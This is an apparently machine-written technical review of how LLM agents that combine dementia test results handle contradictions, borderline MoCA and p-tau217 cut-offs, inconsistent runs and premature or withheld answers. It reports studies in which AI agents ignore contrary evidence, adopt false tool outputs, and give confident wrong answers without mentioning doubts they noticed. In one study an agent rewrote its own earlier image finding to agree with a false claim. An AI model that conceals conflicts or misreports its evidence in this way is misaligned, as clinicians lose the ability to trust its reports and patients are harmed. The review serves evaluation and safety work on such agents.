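Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit didn't cover agents that use tools, and some of these failures should be less common in those agents. AD-CARE's aggregator reads the results of a blood test and a brain-volume program, which measure different things. Neither result influences the other, though the tools can still share errors.

The aggregator could still show authority bias if it trusts a result because of the tool's name. This is harder to judge than deference to a job title because medical tests differ in accuracy. An agent is right to favour amyloid PET over a blood test with a low cut-off if it does so because of the tests' error rates. But an agent that favours any result labelled "PET" will also trust an outdated scan taken before the patient received an amyloid-removing drug.

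Outvoting, where the majority of results overrides a contradictory one, should carry over fully, since it requires only several results and a count. In ADAgent's sample case, GPT-4o explained away the one classifier result that contradicted the others, citing only the majority against it.

Contradiction neglect probably carries over to agents that combine diagnostic results. An agent that checked only whether the results supported the same label would miss the second disease in the 89-year-old man with probable LATE. His amyloid scan and shrunken hippocampus could each support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, but he had too little tau to explain the shrinkage.

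An aggregator may lose contradictory findings if it summarizes its tools' outputs before weighing them or reads its own earlier reports. AD-CARE has to list the evidence against its diagnosis in its report, which should make such omissions less common. However, this doesn't ensure that the agent uses the evidence, because it can fill in the list and leave the diagnosis unchanged.

### Evidence from agents that read results

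The closest medical test is *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which examined whether single agents notice when a false finding contradicts their own reading. Each agent first assessed an image and then received a false claim about it, attributed to a source such as a tool or a radiologist. The cases in which an agent adopted the false claim were divided into eleven groups, by model and condition. Agents never mentioned the conflict in ten of these groups, and mentioned it in 2 of 13 cases in the other.

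Most of these agents cited the image as the basis for their new, wrong answer. In one case, the strongest model had first written that both sides of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape. After the false claim, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image and noted that this agreed with the radiologist. This is worse than explaining a finding away, because the agent replaced the contrary finding with one that supported the claim. A doctor who saw only the second report could not tell from it that there had been a conflict.

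This was a small pilot study, and these figures cover only cases in which the agent accepted a false claim, so they don't show how often agents reject one. The agents were also contradicting their own reading of an image, whereas a dementia aggregator would usually compare two tools' outputs. Still, the study shows that an agent can produce a false consensus on its own.

Agents can also overlook contrary results that arrive late. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with smoking-related lung inflammation. Early scans and cell samples suggested cancer, but the abnormal area later shrank and a biopsy gave further evidence against cancer. The model overlooked both later findings and diagnosed lung cancer.

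Studies outside medicine give a better idea of which fault is most common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found 68 in which the agent had received evidence against its mistake before the mistake showed. Agents didn't mention the evidence in 41 runs, about twice as many as the 19 in which they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. They acted on it in only 7. Because the study started from failures, its figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general.

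Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or retrying, but this rarely helped and never fully removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. AD-CARE's planner re-runs a tool when a check fails, which could also leave a mistaken interpretation uncorrected.

Other studies found the same faults in different kinds of work:

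- In a chemistry task from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms. The instrument showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway, which is non-use of an instrument reading.
- *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where coding agents would find them. When two models saw a solution and didn't use it, their reasoning failed to mention it more than 96% of the time on one set of tasks.
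- *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counted 300 logs in which agents ignored a relevant result or failed to share it, compared with 14 in which they misread one.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in five fields, including medicine. When a task needed a tool, the tool returned a value that the model was unlikely to guess, so an answer that didn't use the value was easy to detect. The best model used its tools properly 86% of the time. The score also counts skipping a tool or inventing its output as failures, so ignored results don't account for all of the remaining 14%.

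None of these studies used dementia records, and most of their tasks had one checkable answer. When a blood test is positive but a scan shows a normal hippocampus, the scan result may be easier for an agent to overlook than the contradictions in those tasks, because the agent can ignore the scan and still get the diagnosis right.

### When an agent should set a result aside

An agent can also go wrong by trusting a faulty tool. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) points out that a medical tool's output is often relevant but wrong. For example, a program might mismeasure the cup-to-disc ratio, a proportion in the optic nerve that doctors use to screen for glaucoma. An agent with a reason to doubt that measurement would be right to discard it.

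Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false outputs from a web search, a program that runs code and a second language model. On average, the models adopted the false output more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Some models questioned the false output in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, but adopted the false one anyway.

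Instructing an agent to rely on every tool's results is risky. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent whose answers stay consistent with its tools' measurements, but its developers acknowledge that it may pass on incorrect measurements and haven't established whether it can detect them. Such an agent would score well on a test of whether agents ignore results, but it could still repeat a faulty measurement.

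*CXRAgent* (2025) lists weak methods for reconciling conflicting tools as a persistent problem in medical imaging agents, but some agents handle disagreement more carefully. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) describes a cancer system with an explicit step for detecting conflicts. When its radiology and endoscopy agents disagreed about a tumour, the coordinating agent often asked for confirmation from a tissue sample. The comparison system more often gave a confident answer despite the conflict. Clinicians who later reviewed the requests judged them appropriate, although this part of the evaluation was an inspection of logs rather than a controlled test.

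An agent that doubts a test result needs a reason from the patient's record or from what researchers know about the test. Kidney disease would be a reason to doubt the 72-year-old's p-tau217 result, but her normal hippocampus would not.

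## Are borderline scores handled consistently?

The 72-year-old scored 25 on the MoCA, one point below the usual normal range. Recalling one more word after the delay would have put her within it. An aggregator that handles such scores consistently gives the same answer whenever it reads the same record, and changes its diagnosis only slightly when a score changes slightly. Cut-offs make the second requirement difficult to meet because a one-point difference can change a score's label from "normal" to "abnormal".

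### Disputed cut-offs

A score of at least 24 on the MMSE or 26 on the MoCA usually counts as normal. *Test-retest reliability of the Mini Nutritional Assessment*, a study of stroke patients, uses the common MMSE bands of 24 to 30 for no impairment and 18 to 23 for mild impairment.

Neither cut-off is settled. *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders* (Thomann, Berres and colleagues, 2020) compared both tests with the diagnoses of 496 patients at a memory clinic in Basel, which specialists had made without using the MoCA. The best MMSE cut-off for separating mild impairment from normal findings was 29, five points above the usual one. The original MoCA cut-off of 26 missed 14% of patients with mild impairment and flagged 37% of those with normal findings. Lowering the cut-off to 24 reduced the share of normal patients flagged to 8%, but it missed 35% of the mildly impaired.

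*Functional cognitive performance augments cognitive screening data in older adults* notes that researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for the MoCA, and cites a meta-analysis that favoured 23. *Adherence to the MIND diet and the odds of mild cognitive impairment* uses two definitions of impairment, a score below 26 and a score below 24.

The cut-off also varies between language versions and study populations. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* lists validation studies that counted 25 or below as impaired on the Japanese version, 24 or below on the Polish version, and 21 or below in another study. The 72-year-old's score of 25 would count as impaired under the first cut-off and well within the normal range under the last.

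People with less schooling also tend to score lower for reasons unrelated to disease. In Basel, people with fewer than 12 years of education received one extra point. *Validation of the German Montreal-Cognitive-Assessment-H for hearing-impaired* describes a version that adds two points for people with 12 years or fewer. If the 72-year-old left school at 15, her score of 25 might need an extra point, or it might already include one. An aggregator can determine which only if the record gives the test version, her years of education and whether anyone adjusted the score.

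### What the word "impaired" leaves out

Thomann and colleagues' results for different cut-offs also show how common each range of scores was in the two groups:

| MoCA score | Mild impairment (159 patients) | Normal findings (49 patients) | Likelihood ratio for impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 or below | 65% | 8% | 8.1 |
| 24 or 25 | 21% | 29% | 0.7 |
| 26 or above | 14% | 63% | 0.2 |

Everyone in the first two rows falls below the original cut-off. If the aggregator receives only "below the cut-off", the correct likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.37, or 2.3, which is moderate evidence of impairment. But that evidence comes entirely from people who scored 23 or below. Scores of 24 and 25 were slightly more common in the normal group. With only 49 people in that group, the true ratio for these scores could well be 1, but it is unlikely to be as high as 2.3.

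Thomann and colleagues therefore recommend two cut-offs. A score of 23 or below suggests impairment, 27 or above suggests normal cognition, and 24 to 26 calls for further examination. The 72-year-old's score is in the middle of the 24 to 26 range.

### The chance of a different result next time

Feeney, Savva and colleagues tested about 130 people aged 55 and over in Ireland twice, typically three months apart (*Measurement Error, Reliability, and Minimum Detectable Change in the Mini-Mental State Examination*, 2016). The standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's score and their long-run average, was 1.0 point on the MMSE and 1.5 points on the MoCA. A change is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches 3 points on the MMSE or 4 on the MoCA.

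These figures give the probability that someone one point above the MoCA cut-off, with a score of 27, would score below 26 on a second test. Both scores contain error, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. The boundary between 25 and 26 is 25.5. If the differences follow a bell curve,

P(second score below 26) = Φ((25.5 − 27) / 2.1) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

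where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. About one person in four would change from normal to impaired without any change in their brain.

This calculation leaves out two effects. A score above the group's average is partly luck, so the next one tends to be lower, which raises the probability to about 30%. Practice lowers the probability, because people scored 0.4 points higher on average the second time. With both effects included, the probability is 23%.

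Someone who scores exactly 26 has about a 41% chance of scoring below 26 next time. By the same calculation, the 72-year-old has a 41% chance of scoring in the normal range next time, or nearly 50% after allowing for practice, so her score gives almost no information about which side of the cut-off she is really on.

The MoCA may be even less reliable over longer periods. Floden, Curran and colleagues (2025) retested 97 people after about a year in *Comparing the Brief Assessment of Cognitive Health and Montreal Cognitive Assessment*. Reliability was 0.48, compared with 0.81 in the Irish study, on a scale where 1 means all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. Some people may really have changed in a year, but in a subgroup of 52, changes in MoCA scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with changes on a full set of cognitive tests. An agent that reports a decline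 because a score fell from 27 last year to 25 this year would be treating noise as a real change.

### Intermediate p-tau217 results

Laboratories can treat p-tau217 as Thomann and colleagues treated the MoCA. *Cut‐points and gray zones* explains the method. Researchers choose a lower cut-off that keeps sensitivity high, often at 95%, so that few people with amyloid fall below it. They choose an upper cut-off that keeps specificity high, so that few people without amyloid exceed it. Anyone in between gets an intermediate result. Some researchers start from a statistical model that also includes age and APOE ε4, in which case the patient's category may already reflect her genotype.

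*Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* lists published cut-offs that range from 0.14 to 0.23 pg/mL for the lower limit and from 0.34 to 0.56 pg/mL for the upper. The intermediate zone between them typically contains 12% to 30% of patients, and it grows as researchers accept fewer errors. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217*, the zone contained 27% of patients when sensitivity and specificity were both set at 95%, and about 61% when both were set at 97.5%.

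Cut-offs don't transfer between manufacturers. *Validation of the robustness of blood-based biomarkers for predicting amyloid-β positivity* sets the lower and upper cut-offs for LiCA, a Chinese assay, at 0.37 and 0.47 pg/mL. A reading of 0.36 is therefore negative on LiCA but would be intermediate or positive on Lumipulse.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the first cleared Alzheimer's blood test shows what each category is worth. This test divides p-tau217 by amyloid-beta 42, one form of the amyloid fragment. A ratio of 0.00370 or less is negative, 0.00738 or more is positive, and anything in between is indeterminate. The manufacturer compared it with amyloid PET or spinal fluid in 499 people. The last column applies each likelihood ratio to the 72-year-old's 40% prior:

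| Result | With amyloid (255) | Without amyloid (244) | Likelihood ratio | Her probability of amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 201 | 18 | 10.7 | 88% |
| Indeterminate | 49 | 49 | 0.96 | 39% |
| Negative | 5 | 177 | 0.03 | 2% |

An indeterminate result was about equally common in people with amyloid (19%) and without it (20%), so it barely changes her probability of having amyloid. Within the margin of error, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.36, which would put her probability between 31% and 48%.

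Half of the people in the table with indeterminate results had amyloid, but so did half of everyone in the study, so an indeterminate result barely changes the probability of amyloid. In a family practice where 10% of similar patients have amyloid, the probability after an indeterminate result is still about 10%. An aggregator could mistakenly use the table to assign a 50% probability to any patient with an indeterminate result. *FDA Clears First and Only Single-Biomarker Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease Assessment* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the newer Roche test uses the same cut-offs in primary care and specialist clinics, so this mistake could become common.

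The usual recommendation for an intermediate result is a different kind of test. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a consensus statement by Belgian experts, advises confirming the result with spinal fluid or amyloid PET. The Italian societies' position paper, *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis*, finds no formal reason to repeat the blood test unless someone suspects a problem with the sample or the analysis. It suggests reporting the result as "not conclusive for confirming or excluding amyloid pathology". An aggregator could use that wording unchanged, whereas "mildly positive" or "early Alzheimer's changes" would overstate the evidence.

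Laboratory staff could miscalculate the FDA-cleared ratio, because the instrument reports only the two concentrations and they have to do the division themselves. An agent that received both concentrations could check the arithmetic. The reagent batch can also affect the result. *Alzheimer’s disease as a multilevel pathological network* cites a 2026 FDA recall record for certain lots of this test that could produce inaccurate positive or indeterminate results.

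### Different answers to the same case

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same record can lead to different diagnoses on different runs. If an agent labels a patient "MCI" with probability p and "normal" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 4% for a clear case with p = 0.98 and 48% for a borderline case with p = 0.6. An agent could therefore have a low average disagreement rate even if its runs disagreed almost half the time on borderline patients.

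MedOrch's results on predicting progression give a rough idea of how often an agent's answer changes between attempts on the same patient. Its accuracy was at least 11 points higher when only one of five attempts had to be correct than when it had a single attempt. If both figures come from the same setup, the agent gave both right and wrong answers for at least 11% of patients. MedOrch was forecasting with GPT-4o, so the rate for diagnosis with a current model could be much lower.

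Developers can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most probable word. That makes the answer repeatable, but the evidence is no clearer. A patient whom the agent would have called "MCI" in 60% of runs now gets that label every time, and her doctor can't tell that it was a close decision. It is more useful to run a borderline case perhaps 20 times and report how the answers split.

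The same case information can also arrive in a different order or with a different instruction. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited test of this. It used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The researchers tested Llama 2 and its descendants because privacy rules barred them from sending the records to OpenAI or Google.

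Changing the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and scans shifted accuracy by up to 18.0 percentage points for one disease in Llama 2 Chat, and by up to 5.4 points in the steadiest model, WizardLM. The best order differed for each disease, so using one fixed order would not have solved the problem. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation by 10.6 points.

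Those figures are now out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports them alongside better results from newer models on listing possible diagnoses. However, 2026 results from Feng and colleagues show that models newer than Llama 2 are still sensitive to order.

### A jump at the cut-off

A one-point change in a score should change the diagnosis a little. The averages and spreads that Thomann and colleagues report for the MoCA make it possible to estimate how much. These figures assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve and that half of similar patients have mild impairment:

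| MoCA score | Probability of impairment from the exact score | Probability from "above" or "below" the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 19% | 18% |
| 26 | 25% | 18% |
| 25 | 35% | 70% |
| 24 | 50% | 70% |
| 23 | 68% | 70% |

A drop in score from 26 to 25 should raise the probability by about 10 points. An agent that uses only the label would raise it by 52 points. For a patient who scored 25, like the 72-year-old, it would report twice the correct probability.

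The FDA-cleared blood test has an even sharper cutoff. A ratio of 0.00737 is indeterminate and 0.00738 is positive, so an aggregator that used the published likelihood ratios for these categories would raise the 72-year-old's probability from 39% to 88% on a difference of 0.00001. Those likelihood ratios are averages over everyone in a category, so they overstate the evidence of amyloid for a patient just inside the positive range and understate it for one just below.

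A developer can look for such jumps by changing the 72-year-old's MoCA score one point at a time from 20 to 30, while keeping the rest of her record fixed, and running each version many times. The probability of impairment should fall smoothly as the score rises, while the probability of amyloid should hardly change. If the change from 25 to 26 is several times larger than the changes on either side, the agent is applying the cut-off as a rule. The same test works for p-tau217.

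Hager and colleagues ran a more basic test. They gave each model a laboratory result with its normal range and asked whether the result was below, within or above it. Llama 2 Chat classified 26.5% of low results and 50.1% of high results correctly, and the best model got 70.2% and 77.2% right. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so these rates are weak evidence about an agent built today. But a developer could repeat the experiment on an aggregator's own inputs in an afternoon.

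In that study, Hager and colleagues found that deleting all the normal laboratory results generally improved accuracy. This would be harmful in dementia if a developer did the same with every kind of result. It would delete the finding that the 72-year-old's hippocampus is normal, which is the only evidence against amyloid in her record.

More recent tests of laboratory interpretation may not include borderline results. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 100 cases and found few unsafe recommendations. But all the cases came from one textbook, and textbook cases are usually clearer than real records, where results may be missing or contradictory.

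Another option is to make the final decision without the language model. *DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews the patient and converts the answers into the six ratings that make up the CDR. A decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no rules, then determines the overall stage. The tree matched the official scoring in 99.86% of test records, and it always gives the same stage for the same six ratings.

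This solves only part of the problem, because the language model still has to choose a memory rating of 0 or 0.5 for a statement like "she sometimes forgets appointments". Alshamlan has not yet measured how accurately it chooses. If the rating varies between runs, the tree will produce different stages. The official CDR rules also assign stages in steps, so even a tree that copies them perfectly can turn a small change in a rating into a jump between stages.

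### When the same score should count differently

There are two reasons an agent may be right to treat a MoCA score of 25 as normal in one patient and worrying in another, even though this looks inconsistent.

The first is that the patients had different probabilities of disease before the test. In the FDA summary, 37% of people aged 52 to 65 with an indeterminate blood result had amyloid, compared with 62.5% of those aged 71 to 75. The result changed the probability of amyloid little in either group. Amyloid was more common overall in the older group (59%, compared with 29%), so the agent should reach different conclusions from the same reading.

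The other reason is that a second finding can change how informative the score is. A 25 is stronger evidence of decline in a retired professor who scored 30 two years ago than in someone who left school at 12. A positive blood test may also be stronger evidence in younger patients. In the FDA data, 1 of 74 people without amyloid tested positive at ages 52 to 65, and 8 of 49 did at ages 71 to 75. The likelihood ratios for a positive test were 54 and 4.8. These groups are small, and the ratio rises again to 9.3 at ages 76 to 80, so some of the difference is probably chance.

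More surprisingly, 22 of 30 people with traumatic brain injury tested positive on the FDA-cleared ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid-beta 42. The group's typical p-tau217 level was less than twice that of cognitively normal people, but their amyloid-beta 42 was only about a fifth as high, so the ratio was high mainly because its denominator was low. The FDA summary doesn't give these patients' amyloid status, so some of the positives may be correct. Still, an aggregator given both concentrations and the injury history would have good reason to give the result less weight.

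Language models let one finding change the effect of another. They often do this sensibly, since medical reviewers accepted most of the strong interactions Liao and colleagues showed them.

An agent makes a mistake if it interprets the same borderline score differently because of a second finding that has no bearing on how the score arises. Suppose it describes a MoCA of 25 as "within normal limits" when p-tau217 is low and as "consistent with early impairment" when p-tau217 is high. The blood test may change how likely impairment is, but it doesn't make the MoCA more accurate. If the agent has already used the blood result, interpreting the MoCA more severely because of that result counts it twice.

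Comparing odds shows whether an agent weighs a borderline MoCA score consistently. Based on the Basel figures, lowering the score from 28 to 24 should multiply the odds of mild impairment by about five. An agent can start from different odds depending on whether p-tau217 is low or high, but the lower score should multiply those odds by about five in either case.

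## Does the agent know when the evidence is insufficient?

An agent that weighs the 72-year-old's results correctly will be 76% confident that she has amyloid. Whether the evidence is sufficient is a separate question, and the answer depends on the decision. Evidence is sufficient for a decision when no result the doctor could still obtain would change it. By the thresholds used earlier, her evidence is sufficient to refer her to a memory clinic but not to prescribe an antibody drug. For the drug decision, the agent should report that the blood test and the scan disagree and request a spinal fluid test.

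Good calibration doesn't remove the need for this. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply, so that amyloid is present in about 76 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 76% chance. To measure the gap, evaluators sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

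Here nᵦ is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every diagnosis but is right in only 60% of them has a calibration error of 30 percentage points. A model with no calibration error could still stop one test too early, because the measure covers only the answers the model gives and doesn't account for test results it hasn't received.

### Answering too early or never

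MedEVM, the benchmark used in the reordering experiment by Feng and colleagues, directly tests whether a model waits when the evidence is insufficient. The researchers split 1,050 published case reports from across medicine into single findings, about 26 per case. The model receives the findings one at a time and, after each, either waits or chooses one of ten diagnoses. A choice is final, and a model that is still waiting after the last finding fails the case.

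Each case has a point of sufficiency, the first finding at which the evidence rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three other language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6) marked this point independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, it came at the 21st finding. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and accepted 94% of them by majority vote. About three-quarters of the 7,472 candidate questions dropped out during marking and checking, so the selection favours cases with a clear point of sufficiency. When a patient has a positive blood test and a normal scan, the evidence might never rule out every wrong diagnosis.

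The nine models tested were all open-weight. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Answered before the point | At the point | After it | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% |

Every model answered at the right point in fewer than half of the cases. The models that least often answered too early most often failed to answer at all. Some of the mismatch is probably because the right point was marked imprecisely. If answers within two findings of the marked point, before or after, count as well timed, Qwen3.8-27B's share of well-timed answers rises from 46% to 67%, but it still answers too early in 21% of cases.

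Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts, made the timing worse. All seven models tested this way answered early in at least 94% of cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, the accuracy of the submitted answers fell from 73% to 37%, and its calibration error rose from 31 to 74 points. It typically put nearly all of its probability on one diagnosis. Part of that certainty comes from the method, because the researchers measured the probabilities after the model had written an argument for its answer, but this can't explain the drop in accuracy. A model that reasons after every finding may argue for the leading diagnosis each time, and submit an answer the first time its confidence gets high enough.

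Models that answer too early could often have interpreted the findings they didn't wait for, so lack of medical knowledge isn't the main problem. Feng and colleagues reran the cases that each model had answered early and blocked every answer until the point of sufficiency. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model, and at most 6% of the cases went from right to wrong. Blocking answers this way isn't a usable remedy in a clinic, where the point of sufficiency isn't marked in advance.

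### Findings that should have stopped mattering

When Feng and colleagues changed the order of the findings, some pairs of runs both reached the point of sufficiency. By then, the model had seen the same findings in both runs, and the probabilities it gave the ten diagnoses were nearly the same from one run to the other. The final outcomes still differed in 13% to 21% of these cases for the seven models with enough of them to measure. The order seems to have affected the decision to answer more than the probabilities. Some of this is general instability, though, since reassigning the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses changed the outcome in 10% to 29% of cases.

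The researchers also inserted a misleading finding into 318 cases, in a weak and a strong version. In one case, dye injected into a woman's uterus appeared in her large bowel, which showed that she had an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel. The researchers then added an inflamed cervix as the next finding. She could well have had both conditions, but an inflamed cervix can't explain dye in the bowel.

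When the misleading finding came early, the strong version reduced final accuracy by 7 to 27 points more than the weak one in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, usually answered too soon for it to matter. Even after every original finding had arrived, the models gave the wrong diagnosis 4 to 13 points more probability with the strong version than with the weak one. Inserting the strong version after the point of sufficiency made the models rank the correct diagnosis first less often, by 4 to 18 points. A dementia agent with this weakness might read a high genetic risk score first and still overestimate the chance of amyloid after a clearly negative PET scan.

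### A check before the answer

Feng and colleagues then built a control layer that separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. The layer first consults a list, compiled from other case reports, of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. The model then either proposes a diagnosis or waits. If it proposes one, a second call to the same model reviews the proposal, names any missing information that could change it, and quotes the supporting findings. An ordinary program checks that each quotation matches the patient's record exactly. The layer submits the diagnosis only if it passes both the review and the quotation check.

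| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with control layer | Unanswered alone | Unanswered with control layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 39.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 59.8% | 8.4% |

The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 points, but the largest, for Claude Opus 4.8, is misleading. This model, which had also helped to mark the points of sufficiency, was right about 85% of the time when it answered, but it left most cases unanswered. In a smaller experiment on 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when the researchers showed it only its last two actions and changed the answer format, without the reference or the review. The full control layer raised it to 86.5%, so about three-quarters of the gain did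 not come from checking evidence. The model may have kept waiting because it saw a long run of its own "wait" replies.

For the other four models, those two changes together slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain must come from the reference and the review. Removing the reference lowered their accuracy by 12 to 15 points, while removing the review lowered it by about 4. The starting figures are not very stable, however. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17% of cases in the first set of results and in 50% in the comparison with the control layer.

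Adding the review to the reference lowered all five models' scores on ordinary multiple-choice diagnosis questions, where the models received all the information at once. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 77.6% to 69.8%. The scoring counted a withheld answer as wrong, which is harsh because a doctor can act more safely on "not yet" than on a wrong diagnosis. But dementia aggregators usually receive their results together, so a developer should test the review in that setting before adding it.

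### Giving the model a way out

Proprietary models also answer when they shouldn't. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered this to between 29% and 65%. Grok 3 improved the most but became less accurate on questions that had a correct option.

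The same researchers tested realistic health questions that lacked important details. The models answered prematurely in 5% to 36% of cases when the question contained signs of an emergency, and in 73% to 96% when it seemed harmless. A 72-year-old's complaint that her memory is getting worse is much closer to the questions that seemed harmless.

Missing information may not make a model less certain. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), leaving out key details of a medical question changed models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. The wording of that option also affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained in over half of the cases with no correct answer when the option was a flat rejection of the choices, in 25% when it was an admission of not knowing, and in 20% when it was a request for help. A developer who adds a "refer to a specialist"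 option may therefore find that the agent rarely uses it.

An option to "abstain" does not distinguish requesting a test from handing the case to a doctor. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three recent models 50 synthetic cases at four levels of completeness and let them diagnose, ask for one more item or hand over to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen3.8-27B asked for another item in half of the complete cases, although no items were left to reveal.

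The agent's questions weren't clearly useful either. Yang and Wu compared the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same case. The chosen item led to a correct diagnosis in 44% of cases and the random one in 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. A request helps only if the test it names is informative. For example, a second volume from the 72-year-old's MRI would add almost nothing about amyloid.

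### Certain readings of conflicting reports

An agent might detect conflicts by measuring how uncertain the language model is as it reads each result. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on heart patients who had a CT scan of the coronary arteries. For 729 of them, the researchers could compare the scan with an invasive angiogram (dye injected directly into the arteries) done within the next 90 days. Llama 3.3 70B read each report separately and recorded how narrow each artery was.

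For 476 of 1,641 arteries (29.0%), the two tests disagreed about whether there was a serious narrowing. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by the gap in probability between its first and second choices at the least certain point of its answer. The model was highly uncertain slightly less often when the tests disagreed (43.7% of arteries) than when they agreed (46.3%), so its uncertainty was almost useless for finding the conflicts.

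The same measure did help to find reading errors. Radiologists checked CT results for 1,077 arteries, mostly from other patients, and found that the model had misread 110. Its uncertainty was high for 63% of the misread results and 49% of those it read correctly.

The two findings are compatible because a model can be certain of what each report states even when one describes a narrowing of 80% and the other a narrowing of 40%. Of 42 arteries with conflicting reports that radiologists had also checked, the model had read the CT report correctly in 38. The conflict came from the tests, and neither report showed it on its own. Similarly, an aggregator can be sure that the 72-year-old's blood test was reported as positive and her scan as normal, but it has to compare what the two results imply about amyloid to find the conflict. Llama never saw both reports together in this study, so the result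 doesn't show how well a model would make that comparison.

An agent can notice a conflict in the evidence without reporting it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied general-purpose agents on research questions about which the underlying model held a confident but wrong belief. The agents often noticed contrary evidence partway through and then gave a wrong answer without mentioning any doubt. On one set of questions, an agent running on GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in 1.6% of its wrong answers. A short instruction to consider other readings and name unresolved conflicts raised this to 60.7%, while accuracy fell from 30% to 23%. For a clinical agent, the added warnings could be worth the lower accuracy if the doctor responds to them by ordering a test, but the study had no medical tasks.

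### When the missing result doesn't matter

An agent that asks for every missing result would delay care and put patients through unnecessary tests. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether models can tell when a missing item makes no difference. They used 16 clinical scores that add up points and compare the total with a threshold T. With some items missing, the total can lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum:

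- If the minimum is at least T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing items are.
- If the maximum is below T, the patient can't meet it.
- If T lies above the minimum but not above the maximum, the missing items could decide the matter.

For example, the CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of two or more means high risk, so a 65-year-old who has had a stroke is at high risk even if the record has no information on the other conditions. If the record had no information on stroke either, the same patient's total could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

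Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 cases, testing each model only on scores it could explain correctly. When all items were present, the models were almost always right. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models when items were missing. In the cautious prompt, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and claimed that the user would go to prison for mistakes.

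| Model | Missing items irrelevant, simple prompt | Missing items irrelevant, cautious prompt | Missing items decisive, simple prompt | Missing items decisive, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

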